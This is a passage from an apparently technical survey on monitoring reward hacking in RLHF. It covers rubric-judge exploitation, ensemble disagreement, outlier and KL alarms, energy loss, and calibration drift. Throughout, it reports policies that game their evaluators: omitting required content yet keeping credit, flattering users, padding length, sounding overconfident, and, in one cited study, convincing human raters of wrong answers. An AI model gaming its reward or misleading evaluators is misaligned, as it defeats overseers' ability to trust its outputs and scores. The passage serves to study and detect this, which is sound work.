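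The gold reward in both formulas came from a single model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead used a panel of three frontier models from different companies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, and one automated judge produced the reward by checking each reply against a list of criteria (a rubric). The panel graded the same replies on the same criteria, and a criterion counted as met only if all three models agreed. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, while the panel's score peaked in mid-run. The medical policy's HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, and HealthBench scores kept improving.

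Mahmoud and colleagues also computed an exploitation rate every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

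An alarm at 30% would have fired at the first measurement in both runs with the weak judge, well before the HealthBench peak, and never in the others. But this threshold was chosen in hindsight, from one run per setting. The early difference also partly reflects a gap between the judges that the team could measure before training. On the untrained policy's medical replies, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria, according to the panel's majority verdict, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

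A policy can still exploit a newer judge. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both runs, the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. To find out why, they took 1,000 replies that had each earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When the deletion removed only generic statements, they still gave it in 93% and 95%, so the editing alone explains few of the changed verdicts. A policy trained against such a judge can therefore omit required content and lose little reward.

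An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a misleading substitute for comparing scores during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to imitate a larger gold judge, used them to train policies, and compared checkpoints every ten steps. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating.

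In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained with the same judge model before that model was trained to judge ended higher, at 542. Yet the untrained judge agreed with the gold judge on only about 60% of the test pairs, compared with 83% after training.

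These results look inconsistent with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose more accurate judge did better. The test material may explain the difference, since Mahmoud and colleagues measured accuracy on replies from the policy they were about to train, while Raychev and colleagues measured it on stories by people. The judges in the writing study also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause. In either case, the useful accuracy figure is the one measured on the current policy's own replies.

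The amount of preference data used to train the reward model also affects how far a team can optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% over this range. In their theory, the useful KL budget is about log(pM), where p is the share of the data relevant to a typical prompt, so doubling the budget requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons. The theory assumes that nobody collects new comparisons as the policy changes, and the experiments did not include RL training, so log(pM) should not be used as a KL alarm for a continually retrained product.

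### Choosing a reference

Expert raters come closest to what most teams mean by quality, but they are slow and expensive, and a policy can learn to persuade them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect reward taught models to convince evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, mistaken approvals rose much less. Reference raters therefore need time and the means to check an answer, such as sources or test cases, not just a more careful version of the user feedback form.

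An automated judge is practical to run at every checkpoint. Choosing one from a different model family than the evaluator reduces the errors they share, but by an uncertain amount. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that neither family nor prompt style explained the shared errors among its ten judges. Before adopting a judge, a team could run Fan and Yoon's deletion test on it, because a judge that still gives credit for deleted content will miss the same exploit as the evaluator.

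Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and independent errors would have produced almost no such items. At a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges is worth fewer than three.

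A second reward model is another inexpensive check. Meta's team saw two of its reward models diverge while retraining its character model. The second model should be trained on different prompts and labels from different annotators, because models trained on the same labels will learn the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors are substantially correlated, so experiments that use one reward model to check another probably understate overoptimisation.

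Delayed outcomes, such as whether a customer reopens a support ticket within a week, are harder to influence with pleasing wording. They arrive too late to warn about an individual release, but they can show whether a faster check is reliable. A team can run a cheap judge at every checkpoint, have experts rate a smaller sample at every release, and compare both with the delayed outcomes once they arrive.

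The team should not use its audit reference to choose between checkpoints. Picking the best of many checkpoints by reference score is a form of best-of-n selection, so the chosen checkpoint's score will partly reflect luck and the reference's own errors. A team that selects this way needs a separate reference for the audit.

### What to track on matched prompts

The proxy and the reference must score the same replies to the same prompts. Their scales differ, so Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. A team that retrains its evaluator can do the same by having each new evaluator score the initial policy's replies to the anchor set, then subtracting the average from all of that evaluator's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of its scores on those replies also makes the units comparable.

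The team can then compute three quantities for each group of prompts, such as coding, medical questions and personal advice:

- The gap is the average proxy score minus the average reference score.
- The slope is the change in the average reference score since an earlier checkpoint, divided by the change in the average proxy score.
- The rank correlation shows whether the proxy and the reference put replies in the same order. The team samples several replies per prompt, ranks them by each score, correlates the ranks and averages over prompts.

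The slope becomes erratic when the proxy has barely changed, because its denominator is close to zero. Checkpoints should be far enough apart that the proxy gain is several times its standard error.

Rank correlation can fall harmlessly when training makes the replies more alike in quality, even if the evaluator is as accurate as before. For example, if a proxy equals quality plus noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.89. If the variance of quality then falls to a quarter of its earlier value while the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.71. The experiments above report changes in average scores and do not establish how early rank correlation moves. Rank correlation is best used to find the prompt groups that need a closer look.

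Percentage agreement between two judges is even less informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but graders with the same pass rates would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

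When a model improves without exploiting its evaluator, judges that had no part in training also score it higher. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports such a check for a question-answering system that searches documents. Policies trained with a rubric scored about 0.01 higher than policies trained without one on all three measures outside the reward, at every setting tested. These gains are small, but they don't suggest that the policies had merely learned to satisfy their training judge.

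### How many comparisons an audit needs

The simplest audit shows a reference judge two replies to the same prompt, one from the new version and one from an older version, in random order. If the new version wins less than half the time, quality has fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate that is δ below 50%, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a team needs about

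(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 1.96 / δ²

comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 47% | about 2,200 |
| 45% | 784 |
| 40% | 196 |

The team needs this many comparisons for each prompt group it wants to test separately, so ten groups need ten times as many. These numbers are also too low if the judge makes mistakes. The gold judge in the creative-writing study agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. If a judge errs at random on the other 21%, a true win rate of 45% is measured as 47.1%, and detecting it takes about 2,300 comparisons instead of 784.

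Small audits can reliably detect only large differences in quality. Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare the policies from their two kinds of training on 80 prompts. The policies trained by judges that answered immediately won 42 times, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. With 80 prompts, an audit can reliably detect only a win rate of about 66% or more.

Votes from several judges on the same pair are not independent comparisons. In samples of 100 pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a significant difference 79% of the time when it treated every vote as independent, but 52% when it counted each pair once.

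Comparisons with an old release can detect a slow decline that tests between consecutive releases miss. If every release wins 49% of comparisons with the one before, detecting the loss takes 19,600 comparisons. After eight such releases, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the newest version a 42% win rate against the original, and about 310 comparisons are enough to detect the decline. A team should keep an old release available and include it in every audit.

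Random sampling works badly when the failures of interest are rare. In another of Jarmak's examples, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak recommends sampling routine, borderline and defective items in equal numbers, then weighting the results by how common each kind is in use. A check for exploitation should oversample the replies with the highest proxy scores, since training reinforces them most.

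### When the reference shares the proxy's errors

Comparing the proxy with a reference detects only the errors that the two measures do not share. Suppose that true quality falls by 0.2 while the evaluator's bias adds 1.2 to the score, so the proxy rises by 1.0. A reference with no bias falls by 0.2 and shows the decline. A reference with half the evaluator's bias rises by 0.4, which gives a slope of 0.4 and looks like ordinary progress.

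Mahmoud and colleagues observed this failure in the medical run with the strong judge, which looked healthy above. Using the rubric, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had dropped by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Using a panel removed the individual judge's errors but not those caused by the rubric. A reference should therefore use different instructions from the evaluator, as well as a different model.

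The same weakness affects another indicator from that study, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The team puts the rubric in the policy's instructions, samples ten replies to each of 300 prompts, and calculates how probable the policy finds each reply with and without the rubric. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write as if it could always see the rubric. It correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, but it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, roughly at the same time and not clearly earlier. The gap can show when a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether learning the rubric makes its replies better. In the strong-judge medical run, it kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

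Shared errors may also affect the creative-writing results, because the gold judge and the training judges all came from the Qwen3 family. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the checkpoint that the gold judge rated highest began with the same line. General benchmarks can also miss exploitation. In the planted-bias experiments of Wang and colleagues, some of the models that exploited the bias held steady on Arena-Hard.

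### Retraining the evaluator between rounds

If exploitation comes from an evaluator that has not seen the current policy's outputs, fresh comparisons should help. In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues use the RL formula to predict by how much. If a team covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by

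βd log k.

With β = 0.2 and d = 10, a second round adds 1.4 points, a third adds 0.8 and a fourth adds 0.6. Retraining does not reduce the constant loss from noise. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

The four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues partially tests the formula. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and ran most settings with eight random seeds. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds and gains levelled off after about three, which roughly fits the formula. In the first round, gold scores fell below their starting point once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round they stayed positive at that distance, although some overoptimisation remained under every design. Averaging the old reward models instead of pooling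 the comparisons brought no clear gain over using the latest reward model.

The proxy and gold models agreed less closely than the narrowing gap between their average scores suggests. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance, then compared the whole distributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the discrepancy grew again at high KL divergence. A team can look for the same problem more simply by checking the reference scores of the 10% of replies with the highest proxy scores. This check also compares the two scores reply by reply. The discrepancy statistic compares only the distributions, which can be identical even if two evaluators rank the replies in opposite orders.

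Four rounds of training took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 graphics processor. Monitoring, which scored 2,000 prompts with the gold model every 300 steps, added about 18 hours.

Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, a policy trained this way failed to recover. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite fresh comparisons. A missed warning therefore does more harm when the next round starts from the damaged policy, and a team that works this way should audit every release before training the next one from it.

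## Reward-model uncertainty and unfamiliar outputs

Some signals need no reference judgments because they measure whether the policy has moved to outputs that the reward model cannot score reliably. A team can check how much several reward models disagree about a reply, how far the reply lies from familiar ones, or how much the policy itself has changed. In principle these signals could rise before quality falls, but in the experiments behind them they mostly rise as it falls, and none of the experiments measures a lead time.

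### High margins without evidence

A reward model can predict a strong preference only because it has extended a pattern beyond its data. Suppose annotators compared replies of 100 to 300 words and tended to prefer the longer one, so the reward model learned to add half a point per 100 words. Within that range, length changes the score by at most one point, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a predicted preference of 73%. If training then leads the policy to write 1,500-word replies, they score six points higher than 300-word ones for length alone. The predicted preference rises to 99.8%, although no annotator has seen a reply that long.

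A small margin between two replies' scores is also ambiguous, because annotators may be evenly split between the replies or the reward model may have learned nothing relevant to either. More labels would help only if relevant examples are missing, and the margin doesn't show whether they are.

### Disagreement among reward models

One way to detect missing evidence is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Where the data determine the answer, the models should give similar scores. Elsewhere their scores depend partly on chance and spread apart. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five such models and tried three training rewards: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). An invented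 example, with a multiple of 0.5, shows how they differ:

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| Unusual | 0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 2.4, 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.9 |

Training on the mean reward would favour the unusual reply, while training on either of the other two rewards would favour the ordinary one. A team that only wants a warning can keep its training reward unchanged and compute the average variance over a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint.

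The reward models' scores need a common zero point before a team calculates their variance, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If two models agree on every comparison but one scores every reply three points higher, the variance is 2.25 for every reply. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Helping or Herding?* by penalising reward models during training when the two scores in a pair sum to a value far from zero. A team with finished models can instead take each model's score for a reply and subtract that model's score for the initial policy's reply to the same prompt.

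Coste and colleagues followed the simulation design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that keeps each update small. When the reward was the mean of five 44-million-parameter models, the variance across those models almost tripled over training. With flipped labels it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. An alarm should use the change from the ensemble's starting variance, because noisy labels raise the variance before the policy has changed. Coste and colleagues did not compare when the variance rose with when the gold reward fell, so the result doesn't establish that rising variance gives early warning.

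In the experiments with flipped labels, subtracting the variance from the reward limited the variance's growth to about 20%. This reduced overoptimisation, but it also makes the variance less useful as a warning sign, because training now favours replies on which all the models make the same mistake. In their survey, Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about any diagnostic that is also used as a training penalty or stopping signal.

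Scoring with five reward models takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units, can approximate an ensemble without any extra training. A team leaves it on while scoring the same output several times, and uses the spread of the scores as its measure of uncertainty. However, every pass relies on the same learned weights, so the passes share most of the model's learned errors. The reward model's uncertainty contributed little to Abahana's forecast of which prompts would go wrong.

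### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble can have nearly identical test accuracy and still reward different outputs. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs rated the same 16 summaries, they scored different summaries highest more than half the time.

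The reward models also disagreed more as a policy trained. Every 2,000 steps, the team sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Some of this fall could again be harmless, if the summaries became more alike in quality. The team did not identify when any decline in quality began, so the lead time cannot be calculated from this experiment either.

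Agreement among the reward models in an ensemble is weak evidence that a policy isn't exploiting them. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question. All the members learn from the same labels, so if annotators favoured lists, every member will too, and the variance between their scores will stay low while the policy exploits that preference.

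Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately were more robust than ensembles that shared pretraining, but they could still be exploited. Few teams can pretrain five reward models, but building the ensemble on base models from different developers may provide some of the same diversity.

Methods that reduce the compute an ensemble needs also tend to make disagreement between reward models a weaker warning sign. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter network, which reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. Because the layers share nearly all their computation, they probably share more errors than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model may be a better evaluator, but it gives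 a single score, so there is no disagreement to monitor.

### Distance from familiar replies

A reward model converts each reply into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before scoring it. Replies unlike the training data may lie far from the rest in this representation, even if their scores look normal. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model designed to make these distances more meaningful. The model compresses each reply into a short list of numbers, 128 in the best setting. Training rewards the compression for predicting annotators' choices and penalises it for retaining other information, with the aim of discarding incidental features such as length.

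Their alarm, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), compares the current policy's replies with those of the initial policy. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN first groups the current replies by how close together they lie. For each group, the team finds the group's centre and measures the distance from there to the nearest initial reply. The index multiplies each distance by the number of replies in the group and adds up the results:

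CSI = Σ (replies in group × distance from group centre to nearest initial reply).

Suppose 1,000 replies form one group at a distance of 0.5, which gives an index of 500. If 100 of them move to a new group at a distance of 6, the index becomes 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 6 = 1,050. It has more than doubled, although 90% of the replies are unchanged. The index also doubles if the team samples 2,000 replies instead of 1,000, so the sample size must stay fixed.

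The published procedure can also miss isolated replies. DBSCAN gives them all the same label, and the pseudocode treats that label as one more group. If the isolated replies lie in opposite directions, the group's centre can fall close to the ordinary replies, and the index will not detect them. Measuring each isolated reply separately would fix this.

Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only to monitor the training. They built both reward models from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue. On the helpful prompts, the CSI jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The team repeated the analysis with prompts from 16 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a reply as overoptimised if it was excessively cautious, strayed from the request or repeated itself. Most of these replies lay far from those of the initial policy.

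The CSI jumped when outliers appeared, as expected of a measure of outliers, but this does not establish that it rises before quality falls. Wang and colleagues' survey describes the CSI as an early indicator, but Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring has "some latency".

They also propose stopping training when the latest change in the CSI exceeds ten times the average of all earlier changes. This rule is suited to sudden jumps but reacts slowly to accelerating growth. If the change doubles at every evaluation, training doesn't stop until the eleventh change, which is 1,024 times as large as the first.

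### The Mahalanobis outlier test

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a test of each reply. The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reply lies from the average initial reply relative to the normal variation in each direction. If s is the reply's representation, and μ and Σ are the average and the covariance matrix of the initial policy's representations, the squared distance is

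D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A reply that differs from the average by 2 in the first number has D² = (2/1)² = 4. A reply that differs by only 1 in the second has D² = (1/0.2)² = 25, because the initial policy's replies vary much less in that number.

If the initial representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the representation. The team flags a reply if less than 1% of initial replies would have a D² at least as large (p < 0.01). For two numbers, the threshold is 9.2, so the test flags only the reply with a D² of 25. For 128 numbers, the threshold is about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of replies flagged. If nothing has changed, MOP should be about 1%, which in a sample of 1,000 usually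 means roughly 4 to 16 replies.

In practice, the baseline can be much higher than 1%. A covariance matrix for 128 numbers has 8,256 separate entries, and errors in estimating them make new replies look too distant. Even with perfectly normal data, a team would flag about 14% of new replies from the unchanged policy if it estimated μ and Σ from 1,000 replies, and about 1.4% if it used 10,000. Miao and colleagues also filter out extreme replies to make the data closer to normal, and they transform the representations so that hacked replies stand out more. Both steps can also change the baseline. A team should therefore measure the flagged share on a separate batch of initial replies and compare later checkpoints with that share.

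The experiments covered Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled hacked replies by the same criteria as before, and these replies had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged replies stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's comparisons with the initial policy also showed quality falling late in training, but the team reports no lead time between the two changes.

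Using the MOP to stop training early gave Llama2-7B a higher win rate than training to the end or adding a KL penalty, so the signal came early enough to preserve some quality. Any stop before the decline would help, so a stricter test would compare this with runs stopped at arbitrary earlier steps.

The team also tried straight-line distance from the average, but hacked and normal replies overlapped heavily on this measure. This casts some doubt on the CSI, which uses straight-line distances in the same kind of representation, although it measures them between groups and their nearest neighbours.

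GPT-4's criteria cover only repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant answers, which are all conspicuous failures. A policy that flatters users or argues persuasively for a wrong answer could pass all three criteria, so these experiments provide little evidence about such exploits.

### Whether ordinary reward models will do

Both InfoRM papers also plot replies in the representation of an ordinary reward model. The replies are more scattered there than in InfoRM's representation, and some outliers are normal replies. Miao and colleagues conclude that the outlier test applies only to InfoRM. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the distances between groups. Neither paper gives detection or false-alarm rates for an ordinary reward model. The plots are a reason not to assume that the test will work on one, but they don't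 show how badly it would perform.

A team can keep its ordinary evaluator and train InfoRM as a separate monitor on the same preference data, as in the experiments. The distance calculation takes very little compute, but every sampled reply must pass through a second model of perhaps 7 billion parameters.

### KL divergence as an alarm

KL divergence needs no reward model, and most RL training already computes it. It can measure how much the policy has changed since the last audit, but it is a poor warning sign of exploitation because it increases with both good and bad changes. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy should move away from its starting point when the improvement is certain, and that a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors.

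An exploit may also add very little to the total. Suppose 5% of the initial policy's replies open with a compliment and training raises this to 40%, with everything else unchanged. The added divergence is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) ≈ 0.56.

Compliments would not show up in the totals above 200 in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, although users would notice them immediately. Wang and colleagues make the same point about flattery in their survey.

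Limits on KL also transfer badly between projects. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, a KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this reduced performance significantly. When the reward was the lowest score or included the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough. In the InfoRM simulation, which used a policy of the same size but a larger reward model, weights above 0.001 reduced the final gold reward.

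The KL value can also depend on how a team estimates it. Averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio over sampled replies is noisy and can give a negative number, so Coste and colleagues average half the square of that logarithm. In the earlier example of yes-or-no answers, their formula gives about 0.28 instead of 0.37. An alarm must therefore use the same estimator as the runs used to set its threshold.

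### Energy loss inside the policy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for a signal in the policy's computations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The team defines a list's energy as the sum of its absolute values. Energy loss is the energy entering the final layer minus the energy leaving it, averaged over the words and word fragments in a reply. If the list (3, −2, 1) enters and (1, −1, 0.5) leaves, the energy loss is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

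Energy loss rose gradually during PPO training of Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on dialogue and summarisation. It increased more in replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacked than in normal ones, and human agreement with the labels exceeded 95%. The pattern was most consistent in the final layer. The researchers reported that an excessive increase often coincided with the emergence of hacking.

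The gradual rise in energy loss is hard to use as an alarm because it also occurs early in training, when quality is still improving. The team does not give a threshold for an excessive increase. A more promising alarm would count replies whose energy loss exceeds, say, the 99th percentile for the initial policy on the same prompts, since hacked replies tend to have high energy loss. Its false-alarm rate would still need testing on healthy runs.

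The supporting theorem doesn't justify an alarm on the average either. It gives an upper limit on how much replies depend on their prompts, and this limit grows with the average of

(energy loss + α)²,

where α is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. By that definition, α is the average energy loss with its sign reversed. The expression is therefore the variance of energy loss across prompts, and a rise of the same size on every prompt leaves the limit unchanged. The experimental link is more relevant: replies with excessive energy loss did depend less on the conversation that preceded them.

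The best evidence that energy loss is related to quality comes from an experiment in which Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reward. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama3-8B policy to one trained with plain PPO in 76% of comparisons and preferred the plain version in 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the split was 59% to 11%. Penalising energy loss therefore helped, but monitoring it may not give a reliable warning of exploitation.

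### Novelty and exploitation are different

A policy's outputs also become unfamiliar when it learns to cite sources or ask useful questions. KL divergence and average energy loss can't reliably distinguish this from hacking, since both also rise while a policy improves. The outlier test does better, because normal replies from the trained policies stayed close to those from the initial policies and mainly the hacked replies moved away. But those policies went through a single phase of training on familiar kinds of dialogue, so the result doesn't show what would happen after ten releases that added new skills.

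A team can test on its own product whether the alarm detects poor quality or only novelty. Blind raters compare the new policy's replies with the old policy's, both on prompts where the new reply triggered the alarm and on a sample of prompts where it didn't. If the new replies win equally often in both groups, the alarm is detecting only novelty. Comparing two win rates takes more ratings than testing one against 50%.

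A model can also exploit its evaluator without producing unfamiliar outputs. If some initial replies already flatter the user, flattering replies lie within the familiar range. The outlier test examines each reply separately, so it may flag none of them even after most replies have become flattering. Averages are more sensitive to this kind of change. Suppose each reply is represented by a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and the average shifts by 0.5. In a sample of 500, the number of replies beyond the 1% limits rises only from 5 to 10, but the sample average moves by 11 standard errors. A team should therefore track the average representation as well as the number of outliers.

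Updating the familiar range after every release would prevent alarms about accepted new skills, but a team should also keep the original range so it can still detect slow drift.

### Comparing the signals on the same runs

The 2025 papers compare several of these methods as ways to improve training, using GPT-4's win rates to measure whether a penalty produced better replies. They don't test whether the corresponding signal would have warned in time. The energy-loss study comes closest to comparing the signals directly. For Llama3-8B, its penalty also reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's representation, so the two signals are related. But this comparison used finished policies, so it doesn't show which signal rises first.

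The planted-bias runs by Wang and colleagues are a suitable test of these signals because their onset dates do not depend on any of them. A team could save checkpoints from the six runs with exploitation and the two without it, then compute KL divergence, energy loss and the distance in a separately trained InfoRM on the same replies. The evaluator in those runs is an automated judge, so the disagreement signal would have to come from several judges or from several reward models trained on the judge's verdicts. The comparison could rank the signals by lead time, but two runs without exploitation are too few to estimate false-alarm rates well.

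## Calibration of the model and its evaluator

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and what actually happens. Measuring it requires labels, whereas a team can compute reward-model disagreement, distance from familiar replies and KL divergence without anyone judging a reply. "Calibration shift" can mean that the policy's confidence no longer matches how often it is right, or that the evaluator's predicted preferences no longer match what people choose. A team can check the policy with questions that have known answers, but it needs fresh human judgments of current outputs to check the evaluator.

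### Measuring the policy's confidence

A team can ask the model to state its confidence, calculate it from token probabilities, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree in meaning, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). These methods give different numbers, so the team should use the same one at every release.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

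ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|).

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Suppose two releases each answer 70% of questions correctly, and each states the same confidence every time:

| Release | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
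|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 0.02 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.233 |

The accuracy figure doesn't change, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 2 points to 15. If confidence varied between answers, the ECE would be at least as large as this gap. The Brier score barely changes, because here it equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the square of the gap, and the first term is much larger. But unlike the Brier score, ECE doesn't take into account how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy.

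ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. With 500 questions split evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time in every bin would still have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Average confidence minus accuracy has no such bias, and its standard error at that sample size is about 0.02.

### Why confidence rises during post-training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the best-known early evidence, for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measures the effect of instruction tuning in six models. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Wrapping the questions in a chat template added another 2.7 points to ECE,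 so a team that changes its template between releases may mistake the resulting change in ECE for a change in the model.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of models' overconfidence to the evaluator. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when annotators had rejected the reply. Ordinary PPO training then raised expected calibration error (ECE) while generally improving accuracy. A policy can exploit this bias by sounding certain, so rising stated confidence is a warning sign.

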